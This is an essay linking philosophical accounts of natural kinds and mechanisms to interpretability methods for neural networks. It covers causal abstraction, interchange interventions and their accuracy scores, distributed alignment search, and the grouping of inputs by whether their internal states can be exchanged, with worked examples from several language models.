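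Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, goes further and, like some other philosophers, equates naturalness with projectibility, whatever its source. Almost every grouping is projectible to some extent, even "things heavier than my head", so Valero stops dividing kinds into natural and non-natural and instead ranks groupings by how projectible they are. Valero also accepts kinds that Slater's account may exclude. Manolo Martínez, for example, imagines three people in a tense love triangle. If we see one of them at the shopping centre, we learn nothing about the others, but if we see two together, we can infer that the third is probably elsewhere. The properties of some kinds may likewise support predictions only in combination.

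Valero's most useful case is element 117, tennessine. Quayshawn Spencer argued that tennessine is a genuine kind with little inductive power, since laboratories had made only six atoms of it, which lasted less than a second. Valero replies that this confuses what is true of tennessine with how easily we can learn it. Physical models predict that tennessine is solid at ordinary temperature and pressure and melts between 350 and 550 degrees Celsius, and if those predictions are right, they apply to every sample. So a kind can be highly projectible even if nobody has tested many of its members.

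Valero's account does little to explain why any grouping is projectible, though it was not meant to. Patients with multiple sclerosis form a more natural kind than patients with a fever of unknown origin because we can predict more about them, and more reliably. To explain why we can predict more, we have to go back to T cells and myelin, or something similar.

### Shared symmetries

Benjamin Jantzen proposes grouping systems by the changes that make no difference to how they behave. Jantzen calls a transformation a *dynamical symmetry* if applying it before some other change, such as the passing of an hour, gives the same final state as applying it after.

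If a colony of 100 bacteria doubles every hour, tripling it to 300 and then waiting an hour gives 600, as does waiting until it reaches 200 and then tripling it. The order makes no difference, so tripling is a symmetry of this colony. If food runs out at 500 bacteria, tripling first gives 300 and then 500, while waiting first gives 200 and then 600, at least for a moment. The order now matters, so tripling is no longer a symmetry. A colony with plenty of food that doubles every two hours has the same symmetry as the first colony, although it grows more slowly.

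Applying one symmetry after another gives a further symmetry. For example, tripling a colony and then doubling it is the same as multiplying it by six. *Dynamical Kinds and their Discovery* (2016) restates Jantzen's definition of a *dynamical kind* as a class of systems that share a set of symmetries that combine in this way, with a condition to exclude trivial cases. It also warns that some mathematical transformations, such as reversing time, may not correspond to any intervention anyone could carry out.

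Jantzen argues that sharing symmetries is necessary for induction across a class of systems and, to a limited extent, sufficient. The view works best where a few equations govern a system. For multiple sclerosis, it would group patients by the changes that do not affect the course of the disease. Taking an immune drug is not one of these, because its effect depends on whether the patient takes it before or after a year of damage. But patients also differ in many other ways. Onishi and Serpico point out that some people are allergic to a substance and others are indifferent to it, so the two groups do not share all their symmetries. If every such difference counts, each person could end up as a separate kind, so we have to say which ones count.

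### Where a mechanism begins and ends

That difficulty is a version of an objection Craver (2009) raised against Boyd in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*. Scientists often revise their categories by looking at mechanisms. They might split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to involve two mechanisms, or merge major and minor depression if they turned out to share one. This procedure gives an objective answer only if there is an objective way to count mechanisms. Craver argues that there is not, because human interests partly determine the count.

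Onishi and Serpico separate three strands of the argument. The first is that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so its boundaries depend on what we want to explain. An explanation of multiple sclerosis could start when T cells bind to myelin or with whatever caused them to bind, and it could end with disrupted signals or with the effects of those signals on the bladder.

Whether two mechanisms count as the same kind also depends on how much detail we use to describe them. Any two patients differ somewhere in their cells, so a detailed enough description gives each of them a separate mechanism, while an abstract enough one merges multiple sclerosis with other autoimmune diseases. Craver argues that we can't solve this by counting only differences that affect the outcome, because any detectable difference affects something, and our interests determine which effects are too small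 to matter.

Causes and clusters also do not match one to one. People who acquire HIV in different ways can develop the same condition, while the same syphilis infection can produce different conditions in its late stage. Classifications by original cause and by current process will therefore differ.

Craver adds a regress argument, which Slater also uses against Boyd. If the members of a kind belong together because the same kind of mechanism operates in each, we need to know what makes two mechanisms the same kind. We could appeal to a further mechanism behind both, but then the same question arises again. We could instead say that the two mechanisms have similar parts and activities, but then we need an account of kinds of parts and activities.

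The problem remains even if we give up the word "mechanism". Suppose that a property P appears whenever Q₁ occurs with either Q₂ or Q₃. Onishi and Serpico show that Khalidi's rules let us draw this as one point with an arrow to P or as two points, each with its own arrow to P, so the number of kinds seems to depend on how we draw the graph. Khalidi needs some flexibility of this sort to count gold atoms of different mass numbers as one kind. But the same flexibility would let us treat gold at two slightly different temperatures as either one kind or two.

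Craver's conclusion is narrower than it may sound. *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* (Craver 2004) had already explored limits on the common inference in cognitive neuroscience from two underlying realisers to two kinds. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011), which Craver wrote with Kenneth Kendler and Peter Zachar, defends a view much like Boyd's, on which networks of mechanisms define psychiatric disorders and give them an objective basis. *Neuroscientific kinds through the lens of scientific practice* argues, more pessimistically, that research on cognition, as actually conducted, is not well suited to discovering natural kinds of cognitive capacities.

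De Canson answers the objection for diseases, and the answer about levels is the more convincing part. In relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, other immune cells repair some of the myelin, so symptoms partly recede between attacks. In the primary-progressive form, this repair never happens. Doctors and researchers treat the two forms as one disease in some contexts and as two in others, and de Canson sees no reason to think they are mistaken. The choice is also limited, since each form falls within the broader category of multiple sclerosis. Nobody could decide to count multiple sclerosis and heart disease as a single disease, because no single mechanism produces both and nothing else.

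De Canson mostly addresses the boundaries of mechanisms by pointing to an existing literature about which parts belong to a mechanism, without choosing among its theories. This makes a vague question better defined but doesn't provide an objective boundary. Onishi and Serpico doubt that anyone will find a classification free of human interests. They deny that this makes kinds arbitrary, because the world determines which classification serves the purpose people have chosen.

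Khalidi's pairs of predicates suggest a more exact way to put this. Whether a finding about multiple sclerosis carries over from one patient to another depends on the finding. Evidence that immune cells damage myelin carries over between both forms of the disease, but evidence that symptoms recede between attacks carries over only within the relapsing-remitting form. Our interests determine which finding we ask about, but they don't determine which patients it holds for.

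### Applying these views to networks

None of these philosophers wrote about swapping states inside a neural network, so applying their views to the price task requires some inference. It also requires distinguishing the result of a particular swap from the general fact about what swaps would do. Particular results can only be evidence, because if the network handles lira and dollars in the same way, it would do so even if nobody had tested it. The general fact is about the network itself and could be a ground.

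For Khalidi, invariance under intervention would be at least part of what makes a kind projectible, since the arrows in the causal graph are claims about possible interventions. Jantzen gives such facts a similar role, but emphasises changes that make no difference. Suppose we change a prompt from dollars to lira and then set Q, the check against the upper bound, to "true". If reversing the order gives the same answer, the change of currency behaves like a symmetry of the network. A set of such symmetries would define the kind.

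Boyd and de Canson would treat the mechanism as the ground for induction and successful swaps as evidence that it operates in both cases. Craver's regress is less severe for networks. Two patients have different T cells, so someone has to say what makes those cells similar, whereas two prompts to one network are processed by the same weights. The same weights can process different inputs in different ways, so sharing them doesn't settle whether the mechanism is the same, but it gives the comparison a firmer starting point than two patients do.

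Slater could do without swaps. If correct answers, consistency under rewording and similar properties stay together in every context that matters to the network's users, they form a stable cluster, whatever happens inside the network. Valero would require even less. Both could still use swaps to find out whether a pattern will last, as physicists use models to predict the melting point of tennessine. Their disagreement with Khalidi and Boyd matters in practice because, if swap results predict behaviour in new contexts no better than a record of correct answers does, someone who only wants to make predictions has little reason to look inside the network.

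Craver's objection applies fully to neural networks, even though researchers can inspect every activation. In the price task, dollars and lira may well share a mechanism if we say it starts after the network has read the price, but they may not if we include the steps that read the digits and the currency sign. The level of detail poses the same problem, since "compares the price with each bound" might describe how the network processes both prompts, while "compares two-digit numbers digit by digit" describes only one. Some algorithms automatically extract high-level causal variables from detailed data, but Onishi and Serpico note that people still choose the algorithm and its settings, often for practical reasons.

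The purpose of the projection can settle some of these choices. Someone predicting whether the network will answer correctly about a price of 45,000 lira has to count reading the digits as part of the mechanism, because misreading them would make the answer wrong even if the later comparison works.

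## How swapping internal states tests for a shared mechanism

After researchers decide which steps to count as the mechanism, they can use causal abstraction to test whether the network carries out those steps on both dollar and lira prompts. Causal abstraction is a relation between a network and a smaller causal model that holds when corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

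Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The answer is "yes" for two triangles next to two squares, and also for a triangle and a circle next to a square and a star. The answer is "no" for two triangles next to a square and a star. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but experiments have not shown that pigeons can.

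### Causal abstraction step by step

The test first requires a high-level model. An obvious one for this task has three variables besides the four inputs. B₁ records whether the inputs in the first pair are the same, B₂ does this for the second pair, and C is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard define the model for inputs of 0 and 1, but it works for any numbers if "same" means "equal".

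The tiny network they built by hand, with one unit for x₁ − x₂ and one for x₂ − x₁, solves this task. Two more units do the same for x₃ and x₄. Since negative results become zero, the first two activations add up to a, the gap between the numbers in the first pair, and the other two add up to b, the gap in the second. The later layers combine the gaps into one output:

output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

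ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. An output of zero means "yes" and a positive output means "no". If both pairs match, a and b are both zero and so is the output. If only the first pair matches, the output is b − 0.99b, or 0.01b, which is positive. If both pairs differ, the part in brackets is normally negative, so the output is zero, but this fails when one gap is about two hundred times the other.

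The second ingredient is the alignment, which must also specify how activations translate into high-level values. Here the first two units stand for B₁, and their activations translate as "same" if they are equal and "different" otherwise. The next two units stand for B₂ in the same way, and the output unit stands for C. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that every alignment can be broken down into three operations: ignoring some units, grouping others, and merging values. This alignment ignores the network's second hidden layer, groups the first layer into pairs, and merges activation gaps of 1 and 7, since both count as "different".

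The alignment also matches interventions on the network with interventions on the high-level model. For example, setting the first two units to 0 and 1 corresponds to setting B₁ to "different", because 0 and 1 are unequal.

We can now state the condition. Let N be the network, H the high-level model and i an intervention on the network. Write τ for the translation of network values into high-level values, and ω(i) for the high-level intervention that corresponds to i. Then H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every intervention i that the alignment covers,

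τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and carry it out on the high-level model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the condition in the same way, as agreement between intervening before abstracting and abstracting before intervening.

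### Swaps and how to score them

Testing the condition requires choosing values to set. In the hand-built network, we know that 0 and 1 mean "different". In a language model, a state may consist of thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which values would mean "the price is below the upper bound".

An *interchange intervention* avoids this problem by copying the state from another run. It needs two inputs, a base b and a source s. We first run the network on the source and record the activations of Z, the units that stand for some high-level variable V. Then we run it on the base, overwrite Z with the recorded activations, and let the remaining layers continue. In symbols, the result is

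N_{Z←Z(s)}(b)

where Z(s) is the state of those units on the source. The corresponding operation on the high-level model gives V the value it has on the source:

H_{V←V(s)}(b)

As *PLOT* (2026) notes, a recipe for swapping has to specify which parts of the network to change and how, but it does not need a dictionary of which abstract value each state represents. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues instead obtain the dictionary from the inputs. Whatever state the network has when the price is 7 stands for "below 10", because the high-level model assigns that value to the same input. If the network has the same state on two inputs but the high-level model assigns them different values, the alignment is wrong.

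The base is (2, 2, 3, 4), the source is (1, 2, 5, 5), and we swap the two units for the first pair.

| Run | First-pair units | Second-pair units | a | b | Output | Network | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | same, different: no |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | different, same: no |
| Base after the swap | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | different, different: yes |

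The network and the high-level model both change their answer from "no" to "yes". The correct answer to each input on its own is "no", so if the first two units had held the network's overall answer, copying them from the source to the base would have left the answer at "no". The swap also works with the roles reversed. Copying 0 and 0 into the run on (1, 2, 5, 5) leaves both gaps at zero, so the network answers "yes", as the high-level model predicts for two matching pairs.

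A single successful swap proves little, but if the task is small enough we can try every swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues restrict the objects to three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs. Swapping one variable then allows 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and swapping both allows 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. They built a larger network by hand for this version and confirmed in code that it matches the high-level model in every case.

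Networks that learn from data rarely match on every pair. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N_{Z←Z(s)}(b) = H_{V←V(s)}(b)]

D is the set of base and source pairs they test, |D| is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over all of them. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree after translation and 0 otherwise.

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. IIA adds information only when the two inputs differ. In a small example from the 2021 paper *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, training on swaps raised a network's IIA to 100 per cent without changing any of its answers when nothing was swapped, so ordinary accuracy missed the improvement.

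### Finding where a variable is

In the hand-built network, each high-level variable has its own units. Training does not usually produce such a tidy arrangement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

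h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network adds h₁ and h₂, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. This gives the right answer for all four input combinations. The high-level model has one variable for each input and outputs "true" if both are true.

Suppose we align the first variable with h₁ and run a swap with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The high-level model predicts "true", because the first input now counts as 1 and the second was already 1. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs "false". The alignment is wrong, but it fails on only this one of the sixteen possible pairs, so its IIA is about 0.94.

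The network has not lost the first input. It has spread it over both units, much as a walk along a street that runs north-east changes both how far north and how far east someone is. If we turn the axes by 20 degrees to undo the rotation, the first new coordinate is exactly x₁ and the second is exactly x₂. We can then perform the swap in three steps:

1. Rotate the hidden states of the base and the source into the new coordinates.
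2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network continue.

For the pair that failed, the base has new coordinates (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which rotates back to activations of 0.60 and 1.28. The network then computes 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08 and outputs "true". With this alignment, all sixteen swaps succeed.

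In a larger network, a variable may need several coordinates, which together form a subspace. If h_b and h_s are the hidden states on the base and the source, and P projects onto that subspace, the new state is

h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

so the swap carries over only the part of the difference between the two runs that lies in the subspace. Everything outside the subspace still comes from the base.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) is a method for finding the rotation. It performs swaps under a trial rotation, compares the network's outputs with those the high-level model predicts, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, and the researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates beforehand. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses the same procedure.

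Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network that had learned the same-or-different task from examples. With sixteen units in the first layer and eight coordinates for each variable, the high-level model with B₁ and B₂ reached an IIA of 1.00. The best alignment a brute-force search found among groups of unrotated units reached only 0.60. By the third layer, DAS scored about 0.50, the score expected from guessing between two answers. One explanation is that the network had already combined the two comparisons.

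They report these scores for the swaps used to fit the rotation, and take the best of three attempts, so the figures may be somewhat flattering. But fitting alone did not guarantee success. When they proposed a different high-level model, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, DAS found no alignment that scored much above 0.50 in any layer. This model also solves the task perfectly, so correct answers could not have ruled it out. (The result depends on limiting DAS to rotations, since a sufficiently flexible alignment can make almost any high-level model fit.)

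Another of their experiments shows why the result of a swap needs careful description. They used BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". A variable for the relation between the two words reached an IIA of 1.00. But when they searched inside its subspace with a second rotation, they could swap the identity of the first word on its own, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore seemed to contain the two words rather than the relation between them. The same search inside the equality variable of the same-or-different network reached an IIA of about 0.51, which suggests that this network had computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

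The difference matters for projecting a result to new cases. A network that has already computed "same" can treat a new pair of objects like any other matching pair from that layer onwards. If it still represents only the two words, later layers have to compute how the words are related, and they may fail on words they handle badly.

### A criterion for sharing a mechanism

The method in these papers suggests a criterion for mechanism kinds, though none of the papers offers a theory of kinds. Two cases share a mechanism, relative to a high-level model and a fixed alignment, if the model under that alignment predicts the results of swapping internal states between them in both directions. A mechanism kind is then a set of cases in which any two meet this condition.

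In the price task, the base could be a lira prompt with a price of 12 and bounds of 5 and 10, and the source a dollar prompt with a price of 7 and the same bounds. The high-level model outputs "no" for the base because Q, the check against the upper bound, is false. If we copy the state for Q from the dollar run into the lira run, the output should change to "yes". We would then swap the base and source, and do the same for P. The dright network, which outputs "yes" for every lira prompt, would fail this test. If we copy the state for Q from a dollar run with a price of 12 into a lira run with a price of 7, the output should be "no", but the network still outputs "yes".

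Such a swap tests invariance, because it changes Q from outside, and stability, because it combines runs that differ in something the high-level model does not include. Swaps between two dollar prompts also test invariance, but they don't test stability across currencies.

The criterion needs both swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not. A state with no influence on the answer will pass any swap where the high-level model predicts no change, so those swaps cannot show that the state carries Q. They test whether the state also carries other information that affects the answer. For example, copying the state for Q from a dollar price of 7 to a lira price of 8 should leave the answer at "yes", because both prices are below the upper bound. If the answer changes, the state probably also contains information such as the currency or the digits of the price.

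The criterion is demanding because the alignment must stay fixed. Suppose we ran DAS once on dollar prompts and again on lira prompts, and found a good alignment for each in a different part of the network. The network would then compare prices with bounds in both currencies, but with separate machinery. Further training might damage one comparison and leave the other intact. The position variables for repeated names and for multiple-choice questions, which worked best at different depths, would also fail this criterion, even though one high-level description fits both tasks.

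We have to relax this requirement to compare whole networks, because each network has its own units and so needs its own alignment. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the word "implementation" for a set of circuits that share an interpretation, where a circuit is the part of a network that performs a task. These circuits share a high-level model, but their internal states may not be interchangeable. This looser relation gives less reason to expect a detailed finding about one network to hold for another.

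Even for inputs to a single network, the answer depends on choices researchers make. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, a high-level model is a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment. Researchers also have to specify the high-level model before the test. The dollar and lira prompts may share a mechanism if that model contains only P and Q, but they may not if it also has a variable for each digit of the price. This is Craver's problem of how much detail to include, except that each choice of detail now leads to an experiment with a definite result.

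### Swaps as interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt an interventionist view of explanation, citing Woodward. A swap fits Woodward's definition of an intervention well, at least for the units themselves. The overwritten activations no longer depend on the base input, so only the researcher causes the change. If the researcher picks the source input at random, the change is also uncorrelated with everything else in the base run.

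It is harder to show that a swap is an intervention on a high-level variable such as Q. Woodward requires the manipulation to influence the outcome only through that variable. If the state that is supposed to represent Q also contains the currency, copying it changes both, and the answer may change because of the currency. A drug trial has the same problem when patients know what they are taking. Overwriting the activations looks the same either way, so researchers have to rely on other swaps, including ones that should leave the answer unchanged.

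Rotated swaps change only part of what each unit contains. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call them soft interventions, because the units still depend partly on the base input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that these swaps nevertheless behave like ordinary interventions in the new coordinates. Setting two different variables in either order gives the same result, and if we set one variable twice, the second setting replaces the first. A researcher can therefore treat the coordinates as separate variables in Woodward's sense, even though no single unit corresponds to any of them.

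A more important restriction is that a swap can set a state only to values that the network reaches on some input. Woodward's interventions have no such limit. Someone testing Hooke's law, for example, can stretch a spring further than it ever goes in ordinary use. The restriction has an advantage for prediction, because forcing a network into a state it would never enter may reveal little about how it will treat real prompts. However, it applies only to the copied state, so a lira run that contains a dollar run's state for Q may still be a combination that no prompt would produce.

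Lorenz and Tull (2026) formalize the effect of this restriction in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. A *constructive abstraction* requires the network and the high-level model to agree whatever values we give to the aligned units. An *interchange abstraction* requires agreement only for values that arise from actual inputs. They prove that the second is the first with this restriction added, so every constructive abstraction is also an interchange abstraction, but not every interchange abstraction is constructive.

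In the hand-built network, the first two units can never both be positive, since x₂ − x₁ is negative whenever x₁ − x₂ is positive. If we set both to 1 in a run where the second pair matches, the high-level model predicts "yes", because the alignment translates equal activations as "same". But the later layers add the two activations and get a gap of 2, so the final value is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network outputs "no". No swap would reveal this mismatch, because no input puts the units in that state.

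We could repair the alignment by translating the units as "same" only if both are zero. The old and new translations agree on every state the network can reach, so we can't distinguish them by swapping states, just as we can't distinguish "green" from "grue" by examining emeralds before 2050.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) also use the input-restricted version, and argue that passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a description to be faithful to the network. In practice, researchers test an even weaker condition. They try only a sample of pairs, and IIA compares only the final outputs, whereas the original condition covers every variable in the high-level model. Suppose the high-level model for the price task had a variable for the price, which fed into P and Q. Swapping the price should then change the states for P and Q as well as the answer, but IIA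 would measure only whether the answer was right.

In the hand-built network, the choice between the two translations makes no practical difference because no input sets both units to 1. With a language model, researchers know only which states their test prompts produced. A price of 45,000 lira might put the units for Q in a state that no dollar price in the test produced, and the swaps would not have directly tested how the later layers respond to that state. Researchers can at least check for this beforehand by running the lira prompts and comparing the recorded activations with those from the dollar prompts.

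## Sorting inputs by whether their internal states can be exchanged

The criterion for a shared mechanism applies to two prompts at a time and doesn't specify which prompts to compare. In the price task, somebody had to think of dollars and lira beforehand. Li and colleagues instead swap states between all pairs in a sample of inputs, record which swaps succeed, and look for groups of inputs whose states are nearly always exchangeable. They designed this method to show where a high-level model describes a network faithfully, and they don't discuss natural kinds. But the groups are obvious candidates for mechanism kinds, since they come from swap results rather than from a researcher's list of categories.

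### From successful swaps to groups

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the proposed description and not against the network's ability to do the task.
2. Choose a high-level variable and an alignment for it, for example with DAS.
3. Swap the aligned state between every two inputs in both directions, and join the two if both outputs match the high-level model's predictions.
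4. Search for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are joined.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and apply it to inputs outside the sample.

The third step predates the others. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) applied it to BERT in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They used sentence pairs like the one about the taxi and the car, including some with "not", which reverses the direction of the implication. The high-level variable was again the relation between the two words that differ. After about seven million swaps, they searched for groups of examples in which the internal states of every pair could be exchanged. The largest group had only 98 of the 2,678 examples, under 4 per cent. Even so, chance is a poor explanation, because if the swaps had just randomised BERT's answers,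 the expected number of groups of any given size above 20 would have been less than one in a hundred million.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, find that standard too rigid, because one failed swap counts as total failure. The 98 per cent threshold allows some swaps to fail, but it can also admit an input that exchanges with none of the others. In a group of 100 inputs, 99 of the 4,950 pairs may fail, and those could be the 99 pairs that include that input.

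Finding the exact largest group is too slow for big samples, so Li and colleagues build a group from each of the ten best-connected inputs. At each step they add the input that keeps the share of joined pairs in the group highest, and they stop when that share would fall below the threshold. They keep the largest group, remove it from the sample and can then search again. The inputs that remain at the end form a leftover group.

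The high success rate inside a group is no evidence about new inputs, because the search chose members whose swaps succeeded. Emeroses illustrate the mistake of treating it as evidence. The classifier provides some protection against this mistake, since it has to assign an input to a group before anyone has tried a swap on it.

Groups can also succeed trivially. Geiger, Richardson and Potts point out that if every example in a group has the same value of the high-level variable, no swap within the group should change the answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires each group to contain at least one successful swap that changes the output. Li and colleagues base their search only on the share of joined pairs. This omission matters for two of their three experiments.

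### A formula with a known answer

In one experiment, a version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, had learned to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C" with 99.7 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues deliberately started with a high-level model that was too crude, with a single variable for the final answer. At one place in the seventh layer, swaps matched this high-level model with an IIA of about 0.78. The search then divided the inputs almost perfectly according to whether A and B were both true.

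The division would make sense if the state at that place carries only C. After a swap, the network would then combine the base's "A and B" with the source's C, while the high-level model predicts the source's whole answer. The network and the model disagree only if C is false in the source and "A and B" has different values in the two inputs. A, B and C are each true half the time, so if they are independent, "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs and differs between two inputs with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾ = ⅜. C is false in the source for half of these swaps, so 3/16 of all swaps should fail, which gives an expected IIA of 0.81, close to the observed value. A separate search for C also found it at exactly this place.

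Li and colleagues then made "A and B" a variable of its own and repeated the procedure at an earlier layer, where the inputs divided according to A. They recovered the whole formula step by step. They conclude that the network does not use "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers as the formula they recovered.

But one of the two groups from the first division is more informative than the other. When A and B are both true, the answer is always "true", so swaps in that group should never change the output, and a state that had no effect would pass the test. The larger group, where A and B are not both true, is a real test because swaps there have to turn "true" into "false" and back. The division at the earlier layer has the same weakness, because A is always false in its main group, which makes "A and B" false throughout. The evidence for the order of computation therefore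 rests more on the searches that located C, A and "A and B" separately than on high scores within the groups.

### Why the middle of a list is different

The second experiment uses a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt lists ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a particular container. Gemma answers over 98 per cent of these questions correctly. The high-level model has one variable, the list position of the statement that the question is about. If we copy the state from a run with a question about the third statement into a run with a question about the seventh, the network should name whoever appears third in the base prompt.

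Internal states could be exchanged in only 24 per cent of pairs. The search found a group made up mostly of questions about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9, counting from zero, and mostly left out those about positions 3 to 8. If the group's four main positions are about equally common, three quarters of its pairs involve two different positions, and swaps between those should change the answer. Nearly all of these swaps must have worked for the group to reach 98 per cent, so its success is not trivial.

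Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found the same pattern by hand and explained it in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They argue that language models look up an item in a list in three ways at once. The *positional* mechanism stores the statement's position. The *lexical* mechanism stores the word in the question and finds the statement that contains it. The *reflexive* mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself.

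In ordinary prompts, all three lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts. In one base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the matching source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. When a state from the source prompt is copied into the model's run on the base prompt, the answer shows what that state contributed.

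| Information the network uses after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|
| Position: second in the list | jam |
| Word in the question: Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the source's answer | pie |
| None of these (the swap has no effect) | tea |

With twenty statements, position determined the answer almost by itself at the two ends of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the unexplained answers came from statements near the predicted one, so the network seems to represent position imprecisely there rather than not at all. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensate for this imprecision.

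Whether the network relies more on the lexical mechanism or the pointer depends on word order. These models read from left to right, so a word can receive information only from words before it. The network mainly uses the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last in its statement. An answer that comes first cannot receive information about the later words, so the network relies on the pointer instead. In the prompts about containers, the answer is the person, who comes first, so the network probably relies more on the pointer.

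To test the whole account, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that adds a broad peak around the stored position to two sharp peaks for the other mechanisms. They scored how closely its predictions matched the network's probabilities for each answer after a swap, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula averaged 0.95. A model that used position alone averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely.

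Questions about the middle of a list are therefore a little like jade, which is two different minerals under one name. The network answers them as well as it answers questions about the edges, but by a different mixture of routes. They don't form a second kind just because the edge positions form one. The middle group contains whatever failed the positional test, and the mixture of routes changes with position, so knowing that an input is in the group supports few predictions about how the network handles it.

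The last step was to sort new prompts into the groups. One classifier used only the position of the statement and recovered the rule "0, 1, 2 or 9". The inputs it placed in the good group had an IIA of 90 per cent, with 81 per cent of pairs joined. The second figure is lower because a pair counts as joined only if both swaps succeed, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. The other classifier used features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, many of them interpretable. This classifier reached 98 per cent IIA, with 97 per cent of pairs joined.

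This is good evidence that the grouping is projectible in a limited sense. Someone who knows a new prompt's group can predict its swap results far better than someone who knows only the overall figure of 24 per cent. The internal features also did better than position, so position is probably only a rough guide to what separates the groups.

### Cities and languages

The third experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B has a separable representation of the language that people speak in a city. The prompts had the form "People in Paris speak", with different cities. Li and colleagues used a variant of DAS to search for a subspace that, when swapped, changes the language but not other facts about the city, such as its continent and time zone. The method worked badly. IIA was 14.3 per cent on cities held out from the search, and only about 10 per cent of pairs could be exchanged.

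The grouping step still produced two clear groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace preserves a few large language clusters but does not represent language in general.

The failures between languages support the second half of that conclusion, but the first half is doubtful because both groups pass trivially. If we copy the state for London into a run about Sydney, the high-level model predicts "English", which the network would have answered anyway. A subspace with no influence on the language would give nearly the same results, because swaps between London and Sydney would succeed, swaps between London and Madrid would fail, and the search would return one group for each common language. Under the rule from 2021, neither group would count, since neither contains a swap that should change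 the answer.

A classifier trained on sparse-autoencoder features predicted the groups for new cities with 90 per cent accuracy. This shows that the activations in that layer contain information about the language, but not that the network gets its answer from the chosen subspace. These swaps give no reason to think that a mechanism unites English-speaking cities, though the cities may well form a projectible grouping for many purposes.

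### Whether the groups are kinds

Exchangeability need not sort inputs into separate classes, as we usually expect a kind to do. Two samples that are each the same element as a third are the same element as each other, but two inputs can each be exchangeable with a third without being exchangeable with each other. Three inputs to the formula "(A and B) or C" can serve as an example, if we suppose again that the aligned state carries only C, while in the high-level model that state stands for the whole answer.

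| Input | A and B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | false | false | false |
| L | false | true | true |
| M | true | true | true |

K and L exchange, because "A and B" is false in both and the answer follows C. L and M exchange, because C is true in both and so is the answer. But K and M do not. If we copy the state from K into M, the high-level model predicts "false", while the network still answers "true" because A and B are true in M. (Copying from M into K works, but a pair needs both directions.)

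Groups can therefore overlap. On the same assumption, all inputs where C is true can exchange internal states with one another, whatever A and B are, and this group overlaps both of the groups that Li and colleagues found. Their procedure would not report this third group, because it removes each group it finds before looking for the next. L is grouped with K only because that group is larger. The rule against trivial groups would exclude the third group, since all its answers are "true", but it would not exclude every case in which small differences add up.

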